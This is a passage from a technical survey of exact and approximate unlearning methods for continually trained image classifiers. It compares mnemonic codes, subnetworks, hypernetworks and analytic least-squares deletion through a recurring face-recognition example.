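| No defence | 39.7 / 74.6 / 51.8 | 31.8 / 62.9 / 42.2 | 41.1 / 58.1 / 48.1 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 79.1 / 9.7 / 17.2 | 69.0 / 8.5 / 15.2 | 88.1 / 5.3 / 9.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting* | 81.3 / 58.8 / 68.2 | 68.3 / 33.1 / 44.5 | 88.2 / 38.6 / 53.7 |
| The same with MAS | 81.8 / 55.8 / 66.4 | 69.7 / 36.0 / 47.5 | 89.0 / 35.3 / 50.6 |
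| The same with elastic weight consolidation* | 81.2 / 58.0 / 67.6 | 69.3 / 31.6 / 43.4 | 88.7 / 37.6 / 52.8 |
| Codes, with both starred penalties | 75.3 / 84.4 / 79.6 | 66.0 / 57.4 / 61.4 | 86.0 / 64.5 / 73.7 |

The last two rows use the same penalties, so the difference between them comes from the codes. On CIFAR-100, codes raised forgetting by 26 points and lowered retained accuracy by six. The result was better on the cars, where forgetting rose by 27 points and retained accuracy fell by less than three. Measured by $S$, codes are a large improvement, but a company that cares mainly about recognizing its current staff might not want six more mistakes in every hundred attempts.

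$F$ also has a flaw, because it measures only the drop in accuracy. A deleted class that falls from 60% to 5% contributes 55 points, while one that falls from 95% to 25% contributes 70, even though the network still recognises the second class far more often. So we can't tell from the 57.4 for birds how many deleted birds the network could still name.

$F$ rose from 73.1 when CIFAR-100 was divided into two tasks to 84.4 with five and 86.3 with ten. This fits the mechanism, since more rounds of training give more chances to overwrite a class, but the number of classes per task also changed. Retained accuracy fell from 74.9% with two tasks to 67.9% with ten. The method led the best alternative by 13 points when a tenth of the classes were deleted and by six when nine tenths were.

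### What the codes contribute

Shibata and colleagues also trained a version without the mnemonic loss, on CIFAR-100 in two tasks of 50 classes. $S$ fell from 74.0 to 66.2, as retained accuracy dropped from 74.9% to 56.7% and forgetting rose from 73.1 to 79.4. This makes sense because a network that was never trained on Ben's code blended with his photographs doesn't learn to associate the two, so training on the code later can't preserve its ability to recognize his face.

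Even so, 66.2 is well above the 53.5 obtained with the same penalties and no codes, where $F$ was only 41.0. Codes with no connection to the photographs nearly doubled forgetting, so part of the method's forgetting seems to come from the general disturbance of training on random patterns, and only part from the selective use of codes.

Replacing each random pattern with the average image of its class made little difference, raising the score from 74.0 to 74.9. The random pattern is the better choice for the gate, because the average of a hundred photographs of Anna could look like a blurred portrait of her.

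### Scattering the features of deleted classes

Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lifelong Learning and Selective Forgetting via Contrastive Strategy* that this kind of forgetting is slow because the training merely ignores the deleted classes. They add that codes affect the features only indirectly, through the classifier, and are hard to design for *segmentation*, in which a network labels every pixel of an image.

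Their alternative uses *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to place the features of similar items close together and those of different items far apart. For a preserved class, the loss pulls features towards the class prototype. For a deleted class $c$, it pushes them away:

$$L_{\text{scatter}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\lVert f_i - p_c \rVert},$$

where $f_i$ is a feature vector and $p_c$ the prototype. A vector at distance 0.5 from the prototype adds 2 to the loss, and one at distance 4 adds 0.25. The push is also 64 times stronger at the shorter distance, so tight clusters break up first. The method applies the same loss to two compressed versions of the features.

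For classification, the method still needs mnemonic codes, because it has no old photographs from which to compute the features of old classes. The company would have to keep Anna's code through November's training, use it to scatter her features, and then discard it. The features of her photographs would scatter only to the extent that they still follow her code. This method scored 81.7 on CIFAR-100, 64.0 on the birds and 75.9 on the cars, two to three points above the original method. Both $A$ and $F$ improved on every dataset.

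The gain was much larger in segmentation. On Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object, the network learned 15 classes, then learned five more while deleting five of the old ones. The contrastive method scored 72.9, compared with 49.0 for the original codes and 63.7 for distillation restricted to preserved classes. Without the scattering loss, $F$ fell from 80.0 to 57.4. Five passes over the data cut accuracy on the deleted classes from 89.3% to 15.2%. Photographs for a new segmentation task often still contain objects from the old classes, which the old network can label, so the method has real examples to scatter. But the marketing photographs do not show Anna, so the gate may forget her much more slowly.

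Shan and colleagues argue that scattered features rule out leaks because they mean the network responds as if it had never been trained on the class. But this compares the network with one that has had no training at all, when it should be compared with the retrained model, which has seen everyone except Anna. A good face network usually places photographs of one person close together, even if that person is new to it. An attacker could therefore infer from unusually scattered features that the company had deleted Anna.

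### Using codes to find the weights to change

Codes can also help an operator edit the trained network directly. The operator uses Fisher information to find the weights that matter most to one class, then shifts them to raise the loss on that class while maintaining accuracy on the others. Calculating Fisher information normally requires the entire training set, but if the network learned each class together with a code, the codes can be used instead. A company with 100 photographs of each of its 100 employees would process 100 codes instead of 10,000 photographs, and would not need to keep the photographs after training.

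In the two-weight example, Anna's code gives Fisher scores of 0 and 100, and Ben's gives 100 and 0. Raising $\theta_2$ from 0 to 1 increases the loss on Anna's code to 50 and leaves Ben's at zero. Real networks use many of the same weights for both people, so the edit is harder to confine to Anna. Its success also depends on how closely the scores from a code match those the photographs would have given. But the company could make such an edit in September, without waiting for the marketing department. It might also avoid storing 4.4 GB of scores by calculating them from the codes when needed.

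### Deletion between rounds of training

The original method has no way to remove Anna in September. The network retains what it learned about her until the next training round, or permanently if the company stops enrolling new people.

Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, tested a variant that deletes tasks on request, using it to remove three randomly chosen tasks from each dataset. The variant trains the network to give every label the same probability when shown the code of a task to be deleted, and to label the codes of the remaining tasks correctly.

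| Accuracy (%) | Deleted tasks | Remaining tasks | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3 | 89.3 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.9 | 56.6 | 10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 44.9 | 43.4 | 10 |

The network had barely forgotten anything, since elastic weight consolidation with no unlearning step scored 52.0% on the deleted tasks of CIFAR-100. Each on-request deletion also lowered accuracy on the remaining tasks by one to five points. These results are strong evidence against using codes to delete a task quickly, but weaker evidence about the original procedure, which deletes classes during a full round of training. Özdenizci and colleagues also trained for only 20 passes per task on the two CIFAR datasets, compared with 200 in the original experiments, which may have left the codes less firmly tied to their classes.

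A second restriction is that the network has a separate output layer for each task, and someone must tell it which one to use. In the company example, employees would still have to press a button for their department. With the accounts layer selected, the network can only mislabel Anna as one of her former colleagues, so the gate may still open for her. To keep her out, the company would also have to reject uncertain answers, which the experiments did not test.

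### Wrong labels and surviving features

Özdenizci and colleagues note that poor accuracy on deleted data does not ensure privacy. This matters especially here because the codes rely on catastrophic forgetting, which often leaves useful features intact. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) trained networks on two CIFAR-10 tasks, one after the other, then fitted a simple linear classifier to their internal activations on images from the first task. For two common network designs, this classifier was only about one percentage point less accurate than the network had been before it forgot that task.

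Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained a network on ten CIFAR-100 tasks without any defence against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. When they froze the network and trained only a new final layer on the first task's images, accuracy recovered to 41.5%. They conclude that the network still held the knowledge but had mostly lost access to it.

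The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the new layer was trained on the old images. A network trained only on the other nine tasks might also have features good enough to sort those images, and the experiments include no such network for comparison. This is a serious possibility because features from the first part of the network became slightly better at separating the first task's classes after the later training, with accuracy rising from 64.5% to 66.7%. The later training included no images from the first task, so the improvement can't come from remembering them.

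*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) also finds that much of the detailed information about an old task becomes misaligned and harder to reach but is not fully deleted. A linear correction restored most of the lost performance. Among the training methods tested, recovery was complete only for Learning without Forgetting, one of the two penalties that the mnemonic-code method uses. Restricting that penalty to preserved classes may make recovery less complete, but Anna's face shares many features with those of the colleagues whom the penalty protects. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang reset weights directly and rely on later tasks to overwrite what remains, but they concede that this overwriting "is not guaranteed". They also warn that later learning may reactivate what a deletion was meant to remove, so the company would need to test the gate on Anna again after every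 round of training.

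## Giving each task parameters that can be removed

Mnemonic codes leave useful features in the network because every department shares the same weights. If the company instead trains one network on accounts in January and a separate one on sales in June, it can remove the accounts task by deleting the first network's file.

### One network per task

This deletion is exact because the company trained the sales network from random initial weights using only sales photographs. It would have the same sales network if it had never trained on accounts. The deletion needs no old photographs and takes less than a second. Adhikari and colleagues add that the other tasks lose no accuracy and that nobody can recover the deleted task from the remaining networks.

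All this holds only if nothing learned from accounts reaches the sales network. If June's training starts from a copy of January's network, deleting January's file leaves the influence of accounts in the sales network. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) state the condition in general form in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*. They work on re-identification (matching pictures of the same person from different cameras) and train the core of their network only on people whose data will stay. They prove, by following the training step by step, that if the initial weights do not depend on the deleted data and no step uses those data, the final weights do not depend on them either. But if the initial weights do depend on the deleted data, training only on other people's pictures afterwards does not remove the dependence.

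Data can also influence weights without contributing to their gradients. In an earlier version of the code that Chen and colleagues used, a single check for infinite gradients controlled updates to both the core and the removable part of the network. If a deleted person's photograph had produced an infinite gradient, the check would have cancelled the core's update too, so they gave each part its own check. The running averages in some normalisation layers can also carry information without using gradients.

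If each task has its own network, storage grows with the number of tasks. The small vision transformer that Özdenizci and colleagues used in their experiments takes up 20.63 MB, so a hundred tasks need 2,063 MB. An office computer can easily store that, but a hundred copies of a large model would be expensive to store.

The other drawback is that the sales network can't use anything the accounts network has learned. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) compared separate networks with one shared network that rehearsed on stored examples. On CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes, the separate networks scored 63.9% and the shared one 66.7%. On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, the separate networks scored 91.8% and the shared one 91.3%. The separate networks also led by 1.7 points on shuffled MNIST digits. Sharing therefore seems to help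 when the tasks are hard and need similar features, as with a gate that must recognise faces in every department.

The company can get much of this benefit without linking the departments if it gives each one its own classifier and prompt or adapter on top of a frozen pre-trained network. It can then remove the accounts department by deleting a file of a few kilobytes or megabytes. Chen and colleagues point out, however, that such a guarantee covers only the company's own training. If Anna's face was in the collection used for pre-training, the frozen network may still hold information about her.

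### Separate networks for temporary tasks only

Liu and colleagues save space by isolating only the tasks that may need to be forgotten. The user marks each new task as permanent or temporary, and can later ask the system to forget a temporary task or keep it permanently.

Suppose the company hires ten contractors in July. Accounts and sales are permanent, so one main network recognises both. The company copies this network, trains the copy on the contractors, and stores a few of their pictures together with the network's raw scores for them. If the contractors leave in September, the company deletes the copy and the stored pictures. The main network never trained on the contractors, so the deletion is exact. The copy depends on accounts and sales, but that doesn't matter as long as those tasks are permanent.

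If the contractors join the staff instead, the company merges the copy into the main network. It trains the main network to reproduce the recorded scores, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|B_c|}\sum_{(x,h)\in B_c}\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_\theta(x)-h\rVert^2+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{(x,h)\in B_i}\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_\theta(x)-h\rVert^2.$$

Here $B_c$ holds the contractors' stored pictures $x$ with their recorded scores $h$, and $B_1$ to $B_m$ hold the pictures and scores for the $m$ permanent tasks. If the recorded scores for a picture are (4, 1) and the main network currently gives (2, 2), that picture adds 2.5 to the average for its task. After merging, the company can still delete the copy, but it can no longer delete the contractors exactly.

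When the main network learns a new permanent task, it rehearses on stored examples. In the published algorithm, the sum over these examples covers every task the system currently remembers, including temporary ones. If the company added marketing in November while the contractors were still temporary, the main network would train on the contractors' pictures, so deleting them later would not be exact. An implementation has to sum over permanent tasks only, which is how Liu and colleagues describe the merging step.

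On CIFAR-100 the method scored 63.9%, the same as separate networks and nearly three points below the shared network. Starting the temporary networks from random weights instead of a copy of the main network lowered the score to 61.5%. To check the deletions, Liu and colleagues trained five systems that learned and then deleted two tasks, and five that were never trained on them. They compared the systems' predictions on those tasks using a standard distance between probability distributions. The average distance between the two groups was 0.21, about the same as the 0.22 between systems never trained on the tasks. For mnemonic codes the figures were 1.09 and 0.70, so an observer could tell that those networks had once learned the deleted tasks.

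However, the company must decide in advance whose data to treat as permanent. Tom from sales has the same right to erasure as a contractor, however the company labeled his department. If it marks every task as temporary to be safe, the main network never learns anything and the method reverts to one network per task, as Özdenizci and colleagues observe.

### Subnetworks that share weights

Özdenizci and colleagues designed PALL to keep every task deletable without storing a full network for each. It gives each task a *subnetwork*, a small selection of the weights in one fixed-size network. A *mask* records the selection, with a 1 for each weight the task uses and a 0 for the rest.

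Training chooses the mask and the weights together. Each weight has an importance score for the new task, and the mask $m_t$ selects the weights in each layer whose scores $s_t$ are largest in absolute value, for example the top 10%. The method minimises

$$\min_{\theta,\, s_t}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\left[\,\ell\left(x, y;\; \theta \odot m_t(s_t)\right)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. Weights that belong to earlier tasks stay frozen, so training on sales can't damage accounts. The sales subnetwork may still include some of those frozen weights if they are useful.

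When training ends, the method replaces all unused weights with new random values. It must do this because training may have adjusted weights that are not in the final mask. It also stores a few examples of the task in a buffer, along with the network's scores for them. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, the buffer held 500 images in total, or five per class.

To delete accounts, the method replaces every weight that it trained on accounts with a new random value. If the sales subnetwork used some of these, it now works less well. The method repairs it by retraining only the replaced weights that later tasks use, written $\bar\theta$, on those tasks' stored examples:

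$$\min_{\bar\theta}\; \sum_{\tau} \frac{1}{|B_\tau|} \sum_{(x,y,z)\in B_\tau} \left[\,\ell(x,y;\theta\odot m_\tau) + \beta\,\lVert f_{\theta\odot m_\tau}(x)-z\rVert^2\right].$$

The sum runs over the later tasks $\tau$ that remain, $z$ stands for the recorded scores, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The repair involves 1% to 4% of all weights and takes one to three seconds.

The table compares this with separate networks after three deletions. Sizes are for the moment when the system holds every task.

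| | Subnetworks, accuracy (%) | Separate networks, accuracy (%) | Subnetworks, size (MB) | Separate networks, size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 94.3 | 95.2 | 49 | 213 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 72.4 | 73.2 | 107 | 813 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | 62.1 | 61.7 | 34 | 413 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 100 tasks | 86.1 | 86.8 | 90 | 2,063 |

The method saves a lot of space and loses little accuracy, as long as deletions are rare. When Özdenizci and colleagues deleted 50 of the 100 tasks, accuracy on the rest fell to between 78.0% and 81.4%, depending on the size of the subnetworks, while separate networks stayed at 86.9%. Training can also be slow. On CIFAR-10, each pass over the data took about ten times as long as for an ordinary network.

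### The return of stored photographs

The repair step brings back the replay buffer and its risks, but the company needs the photographs only when it handles a deletion request and can store them offline the rest of the time.

The method may not need the stored examples at all. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 70.2% without repair and 72.4% with it, and the difference on CIFAR-10 was one point. That is a small gain for keeping everyone's images. The buffer also can't replace the full dataset, since a network that Özdenizci and colleagues retrained entirely from it after each deletion scored only 34.5% on CIFAR-100.

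### Whether the subnetwork deletion is exact

Özdenizci and colleagues describe their deletion as exact and define the term in the usual way. But their method guarantees only that the deleted photographs did not directly train any weight that remains. Later tasks were trained on top of the now-deleted weights, so their own weights can still carry a trace of the photographs.

Suppose a network has two weights and its loss on the sales task is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2-5)^2$. Training on the accounts task in January left $\theta_1$ at 2. The sales subnetwork uses that frozen weight, so June's training raises $\theta_2$ from 0 to 3. The company then deletes the accounts task and resets $\theta_1$ to 0. The repair trains $\theta_1$ while $\theta_2$ stays at 3, and the loss is lowest when $\theta_1$ returns to 2. A network trained only on sales would have moved both weights from (0, 0) to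 (2.5, 2.5). Anyone who knows the sales loss and sees that $\theta_2$ is 3 can work out the deleted value.

In a real network with millions of weights, the trace would be much harder to read, but by Chen and colleagues' condition the dependence is still there. The masks of later tasks and the recorded scores in the buffer also depend on the accounts weights. Özdenizci and colleagues checked that the repaired weights differ from their old values, but this check does not cover the weights that the method never resets. Deleting the most recent task is exact, because no later task was trained on top of it.

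A stricter variant in the same paper avoids the problem by giving each task its own weights within the network, with no sharing. It needs neither a buffer nor a repair step. On Tiny-ImageNet split into 100 tasks, it scored 83.8%, compared with 85.9% for equally small subnetworks that share weights. With 40 tasks, the scores were 71.2% and 72.1%. A later task can choose only among the weights that earlier tasks left free, so its choice may still depend slightly on their data. Assigning the weights at random before any training removes this dependence, and this version scored 80.7% and 70.3% on the 100-task and 40-task splits, respectively. For a company that cares more about exact deletion than about the last few points of accuracy, either version is a better choice than PALL.

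### Generating the weights for each task

UnCLe, the method of Adhikari and colleagues, trains a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output is the weights of another network, instead of storing separate networks or masks. Each task $t$ has a *task vector* $e_t$ of 32 numbers. When an employee presses the button for accounts, the hypernetwork takes the accounts vector and generates a complete accounts classifier. It generates the classifier in 200 pieces to keep its own output layer small. Each new department adds only 32 numbers to what the company stores.

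Write $H(e_t;\phi)$ for the weights that a hypernetwork with parameters $\phi$ generates. To learn task $t$, UnCLe solves

$$\min_{\phi,\, e_t}\; L_{\text{task}}\left(D_t, H(e_t;\phi)\right) + \beta L_{\text{reg}}, \qquad L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\left\lVert H(e_{t'};\phi^*) - H(e_{t'};\phi)\right\rVert^2.$$

The term $L_{\text{task}}$ is the generated classifier's loss on the new photographs. The regularisation term $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises any difference between the weights the hypernetwork generates for old tasks and those its earlier version $\phi^*$ generates for them. This is distillation applied to weights instead of predictions, so it needs no photographs, old or new.

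To delete task $f$, UnCLe changes the hypernetwork so that it generates noise for that task's vector:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert H(e_f;\phi) - z_i\right\rVert^2 + L_{\text{reg}}, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $L_{\text{reg}}$ covers the tasks to keep, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the erasure. The method runs for up to 100 update steps and draws ten new noise samples at each step.

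Training the generated weights to match random noise shrinks them toward zero, because the noise averages zero. If a weight is 2, its average squared distance from a standard normal draw is $2^2 + 1 = 5$, and if the weight is 0, the average is 1. A classifier with weights near zero gives every class almost the same score. Adhikari and colleagues also tried penalising the size of the weights directly, but with the same settings the model still had 34.4% accuracy on the deleted tasks of CIFAR-100. Using one fixed noise sample as the target erased those tasks but cut accuracy on the retained ones to 21.8%.

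Throwing away a task's vector is not enough to make the network forget the task, because the knowledge is in the hypernetwork. Adhikari and colleagues replaced the vectors of deleted tasks with random ones and changed nothing else. On 5-Tasks, a sequence of five collections of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing, the resulting classifiers still scored 80.9% on the deleted tasks.

### UnCLe's accuracy on retained and deleted tasks

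Adhikari and colleagues gave each method a sequence of learning and deletion requests and measured its accuracy at the end. Every task has ten classes, so guessing scores 10%. The first six methods in the table retrain on past examples stored in a replay buffer.

| Retained / deleted tasks (%) | Permuted MNIST | 5-Tasks | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadTeacher | 92.2 / 10.2 | 54.4 / 8.6 | 61.8 / 14.6 | 52.8 / 15.7 |
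| SCRUB | 10.0 / 9.8 | 9.2 / 13.0 | 29.5 / 10.1 | 19.5 / 10.0 |
| SalUn | 92.4 / 59.2 | 74.8 / 25.0 | 66.6 / 44.9 | 58.4 / 36.0 |
| JiT | 86.9 / 29.9 | 19.1 / 17.2 | 65.9 / 43.9 | 57.9 / 32.7 |
| GKT | 89.8 / 12.1 | 10.3 / 13.7 | 57.1 / 10.7 | 52.4 / 11.4 |
| SSD | 86.3 / 9.9 | 8.9 / 10.4 | 43.3 / 10.0 | 39.8 / 10.4 |
| Separate networks | 91.7 / – | 85.0 / – | 63.1 / – | 54.9 / – |
| UnCLe | 96.9 / 10.0 | 94.1 / 10.0 | 62.7 / 10.0 | 55.2 / 10.0 |

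UnCLe is the only method without separate networks that has high accuracy on retained tasks and chance-level accuracy on deleted ones in all four columns. SalUn and JiT retain more accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but only because they have forgotten so little. These final averages also don't show how much each deletion damages other tasks or how much a deleted task later recovers, which Adhikari and colleagues call *spill* and *relapse*.

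The comparison with separate networks is less one-sided. UnCLe is clearly ahead on Permuted MNIST and 5-Tasks in all three request sequences that Adhikari and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-100, the separate networks are ahead in all three, by 0.5, 3.0 and 3.1 points, though results vary by several points between runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, the difference of 0.3 points is too small to be meaningful, because UnCLe's results have a standard deviation of 3.7.

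UnCLe also lacks the guarantee that comes with separate networks. A score of 10% shows only that the accounts vector no longer produces a useful classifier. Another vector might still produce one, and someone with a few photographs of the accounts staff could search for it. The weights that UnCLe generates for sales may also reflect accounts, because the hypernetwork learned accounts before sales. The deletion step then preserves those sales weights.

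### Deletion as a way to free capacity

A network of fixed size eventually runs out of free weights for new tasks. If each subnetwork takes a tenth of the weights and none overlap, ten tasks fill the network, and an eleventh can only reuse frozen weights until the operator deletes a task. Vahedifar and colleagues warn that mask-based methods can freeze the whole network. In their method, as in PALL, new tasks can use the weights that a deletion clears.

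Adhikari and colleagues tested whether this helps in practice. On Tiny-ImageNet, UnCLe learned 18 tasks and deleted 12 of them along the way. Its accuracy on the remaining six was 55.2%, compared with 50.5% for a hypernetwork that never deleted any tasks. The gain was 2.1 points on CIFAR-100 and almost zero on the two easier datasets, which probably had not used up the network's capacity.

They also ran a hypernetwork that made no attempt to erase deleted tasks and relied on later training to overwrite them. On the same Tiny-ImageNet sequence, it reached 57.5% on the retained tasks, more than UnCLe, even though it still scored 54.3% on the deleted ones. The benefit therefore probably comes from no longer protecting old tasks, with erasure adding nothing. The differences are also not much larger than the variation between runs. A company with a crowded network has some reason to stop protecting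 departments it no longer needs, but erasure itself probably won't improve the gate.

### Whole tasks only

None of these designs can remove Anna alone, because she is one class in the accounts task and the same weights recognise her and her colleagues. Adhikari and colleagues name this as UnCLe's main limitation. Özdenizci and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy to protect individual records, but that would not help at the gate. Making each employee a separate task doesn't work either, because a network trained on only one person can't learn to distinguish that person from others.

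The company can delete the accounts network, photograph everyone in the department again except Anna, and train a new network. This might take an afternoon, and the result is exact. A hospital can't call back its former patients, so it should group records by how likely they are to need deletion, for example by putting all the patients of one short study in a single task.

The designs also need someone to name the task whenever the system is used. Özdenizci and colleagues propose an additional model that picks the task from the input. At the gate, this model would have to learn from the faces of every department, so the company would need a way to make it forget accounts too. With a frozen network and one prototype per employee, nobody has to name the task, and the company can delete only Anna's prototype.

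## Deletion with a mathematical guarantee

Deleting Anna's prototype is exact as long as the frozen network never trained on her photographs, because no other prototype depends on them. But prototypes are only averages, and nothing in that design learns to tell Anna from Tom. A *least-squares classifier* on the same frozen network does, even when the two join months apart, and the company can still remove either of them exactly. Exact deletion without old data is much harder if the network itself has to keep learning, though the company may still be able to prove a limit on how far its network is from a retrained one.

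### Learning from two running sums

The classifier has a set of weights for each employee. It multiplies them by the features of a photograph and adds up the results to get a score. The target is 1 for the person in the photograph and 0 for everyone else. If $f_i$ is the feature vector of photograph $i$ and $y_i$ is its list of targets, training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights:

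$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert y_i - W^\top f_i \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2.$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the best weights in one step, without gradient descent:

$$W = (G + \alpha I)^{-1} C, \qquad G = \sum_i f_i f_i^\top, \qquad C = \sum_i f_i y_i^\top.$$

The photographs affect the result only through these two sums. $G$ is the feature-correlation matrix, and $C$ holds the sum of each person's feature vectors. The company can add a photograph's contribution to both sums and then delete the photograph. The classifier will be the same as if the company had trained it on all the photographs together.

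Suppose January's only photograph shows Anna and has the features (2, 1). With $\alpha = 1$, her weights are (0.33, 0.17). Her photograph scores 0.83 as "Anna", but Tom's, with features (1, 2), also scores 0.67 because the classifier has not yet been trained to distinguish him from her. In June the company adds Tom's photograph to the sums. Anna's weights change to (0.4, −0.1), so Tom now scores only 0.2 as "Anna" and she scores 0.7. The update corrects the confusion between tasks that occurs in most exemplar-free methods, without needing Anna's photograph again.

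ACIL, the method of Zhuang and colleagues, stores the classifier $W$ and the inverse $R = (G + \alpha I)^{-1}$ instead of the sums. When a new department arrives, let $X$ hold the features of its photographs, one per row, and $Y$ their targets for the new employees. ACIL updates the inverse and then the classifier:

$$R_k = R_{k-1} - R_{k-1}X^\top \left(I + X R_{k-1} X^\top\right)^{-1} X R_{k-1},$$

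$$W_k = \left[\; W_{k-1} - R_k X^\top X\, W_{k-1} \quad\; R_k X^\top Y \;\right].$$

The left block adjusts the weights of existing employees so that they give low scores to the newcomers' photographs. The right block adds weights for the newcomers.

Zhuang and colleagues trained a network normally on half the classes, froze it, and added the other classes in 5 to 50 steps. A simple linear classifier on the frozen features did poorly, so they first multiplied the 64 features of their CIFAR-100 network by fixed random numbers to get 8,000 features, then set the negative ones to zero. Accuracy averaged over all stages fell from 66.3% to 53.0% without this expansion, and to 51.1% without the penalty on large weights.

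The least-squares classifier's accuracy hardly depended on the number of steps. It was 66.3% with five steps and 66.0% with fifty, and Zhuang and colleagues attribute the small differences to rounding. The best rehearsal method in their comparison, which stored 20 images per class, fell from 68.4% with five steps to 64.1% with 25. On ImageNet-Subset, that method stayed ahead of the classifier, by 4.7 points with five steps and 0.4 with 25. PASS++ has since averaged 69.1% on a similar CIFAR-100 test, so the strongest reason to choose a least-squares classifier today is that the company can delete data from it exactly.

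The matrix is also large. With 8,000 features it has 64 million entries, or 256 MB at four bytes each, compared with about 6 MB for a buffer of 2,000 CIFAR images. But the buffer is larger when it holds big images from many classes. For ImageNet, 20 images from each of the 1,000 classes take up about 3 GB, while the matrix for the 15,000 features that ACIL used takes up 900 MB.

The frozen network limits accuracy when new classes look very different from those it has seen. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) explains that a frozen extractor adapts poorly, but updating it invalidates the stored matrix's record of earlier data. Further training would put the sums out of date, as it does with prototypes, and the company couldn't recompute them without the old photographs.

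### Subtracting a record

Since learning adds a record to the sums, deletion can subtract it. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *ACU*, turn this into a method they call Analytic Continual Unlearning. The company needs the classifier, the stored inverse and the records to be deleted. Let $F$ hold the features of those records, one per row, and $Y_F$ their targets. The updates are

$$R' = R + R F^\top \left(I - F R F^\top\right)^{-1} F R,$$

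$$W' = \left(I + R' F^\top F\right) W - R' F^\top Y_F.$$

Take a classifier with a single weight, trained on three records with features 1, 2 and 1 and targets 1, 2 and −1. The sum of squared features is 6, so with a penalty of 1 the stored inverse is 1/7. The sum of features times targets is 1 + 4 − 1 = 4, and the weight is 4/7. To delete the third record, the company first updates the inverse:

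$$R' = \frac{1}{7} + \frac{(1/7)^2}{1 - 1/7} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

It then updates the weight:

$$W' = \left(1 + \frac{1}{6}\right)\frac{4}{7} - \frac{1}{6}\,(-1) = \frac{5}{6}.$$

Retraining on the first two records gives the same answer, since both sums are then 5 and the weight is 5/(5 + 1).

Removing Anna takes more than deleting her weights from the classifier. *SPARCL* (2026) points out that all classes share the same inverse matrix, so the data for one class affect the weights of every other class. In the example with two photographs, Tom's weights are (−0.1, 0.4). If the company only deleted Anna's weights, his would stay at those values, although a classifier trained on Tom alone would have (0.17, 0.33). The deletion formula corrects Tom's weights and reduces Anna's to exactly zero.

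Tang and colleagues deleted 10,000 CIFAR-100 images in 25 requests and compared each method's result with a retrained model. Their own method matched the retrained model exactly in accuracy, membership inference results and weights. SCRUB, which had access to the retained data, differed from its retrained model by 7.6 points of accuracy on the retained images and 10.7 on the deleted ones. NegGrad, which needs only the deleted images and trains the network to do worse on them, differed by 15.5 and 12.1 points. The perfect match follows from the algebra, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code is correct and that rounding has no visible effect on the results.

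The 25 requests took 12.68 seconds in total. Splitting the same images into 50 requests raised this to 18.16 seconds. Tang and colleagues report that full retraining takes about 5,400 seconds per request, which makes their method more than 10,000 times faster. That probably overstates the gain, because a company that still had its photographs could refit a least-squares classifier in a single pass. Removing 25 whole classes took under 15 seconds, and removing 50 took under 40.

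### The limits of exact subtraction

The guarantee covers only the classifier. Tang and colleagues leave the pre-trained network unchanged and consider any personal data inside it the responsibility of whoever supplied it. The original ACIL procedure, however, trains the feature extractor on the first task. If the company followed it, the January photographs would have shaped the frozen network, and subtracting Anna's contribution from the classifier would leave that influence in place. The company therefore needs a network that was never trained on photographs of its employees.

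Someone must also supply the exact records that went into the sums. If the third record in the example were supplied with a feature of 1.2 instead of 1, the deletion would give a weight of 0.94 instead of 0.83. Even an unaltered file can produce different features if the company has changed how it crops pictures or the network has a random component. Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, therefore assume a network that always gives the same output for the same input. For other networks, they suggest storing each record's features when it arrives.

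The proof also assumes that every deleted record was in the training data. An attacker could ask the company to delete a record that it had never used. If that record had a feature of 3, the formula in the example would subtract 9 from 7, and a simple check for negative results would catch the fraud. Deleting a false record with a feature of 2 and a target of −2 would pass that check and change the weight from 0.57 to 2.67. A list of file fingerprints would let the company reject such requests.

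Even if Anna no longer has her photographs, the company can still delete her from the model, provided it prepared for this in January. It could keep a separate correlation matrix for each employee, but with 8,000 features each matrix takes 256 MB. Quan and colleagues instead compress a batch of feature vectors into a triangular factor, which takes about 3 MB for a hundred photographs. The factor determines the correlation matrix but not the individual vectors. To delete Anna, the company needs only her factor and the sum of her feature vectors. A prototype, which stores only their average, would not be enough. Two photographs with feature values 0 and 2 have the same average as two with value 1, but the squares add up to 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

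All these stored statistics can reveal something about the people whose data produced them, especially someone like Carla with a single photograph. They also make exact deletion possible here. A trained model and a forget set are not enough for that in general, but the matrix preserves the missing information about everyone else.

Quan and colleagues prove that the order of additions and deletions makes no difference, since both are changes to a sum. Repeated updates to the inverse can accumulate rounding errors, so they recommend also keeping the two sums and solving for the classifier again when the errors grow. In a test of 200 single-record deletions, both versions of their method matched retraining to within a relative error of $10^{-9}$.

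### A guarantee for networks that keep learning

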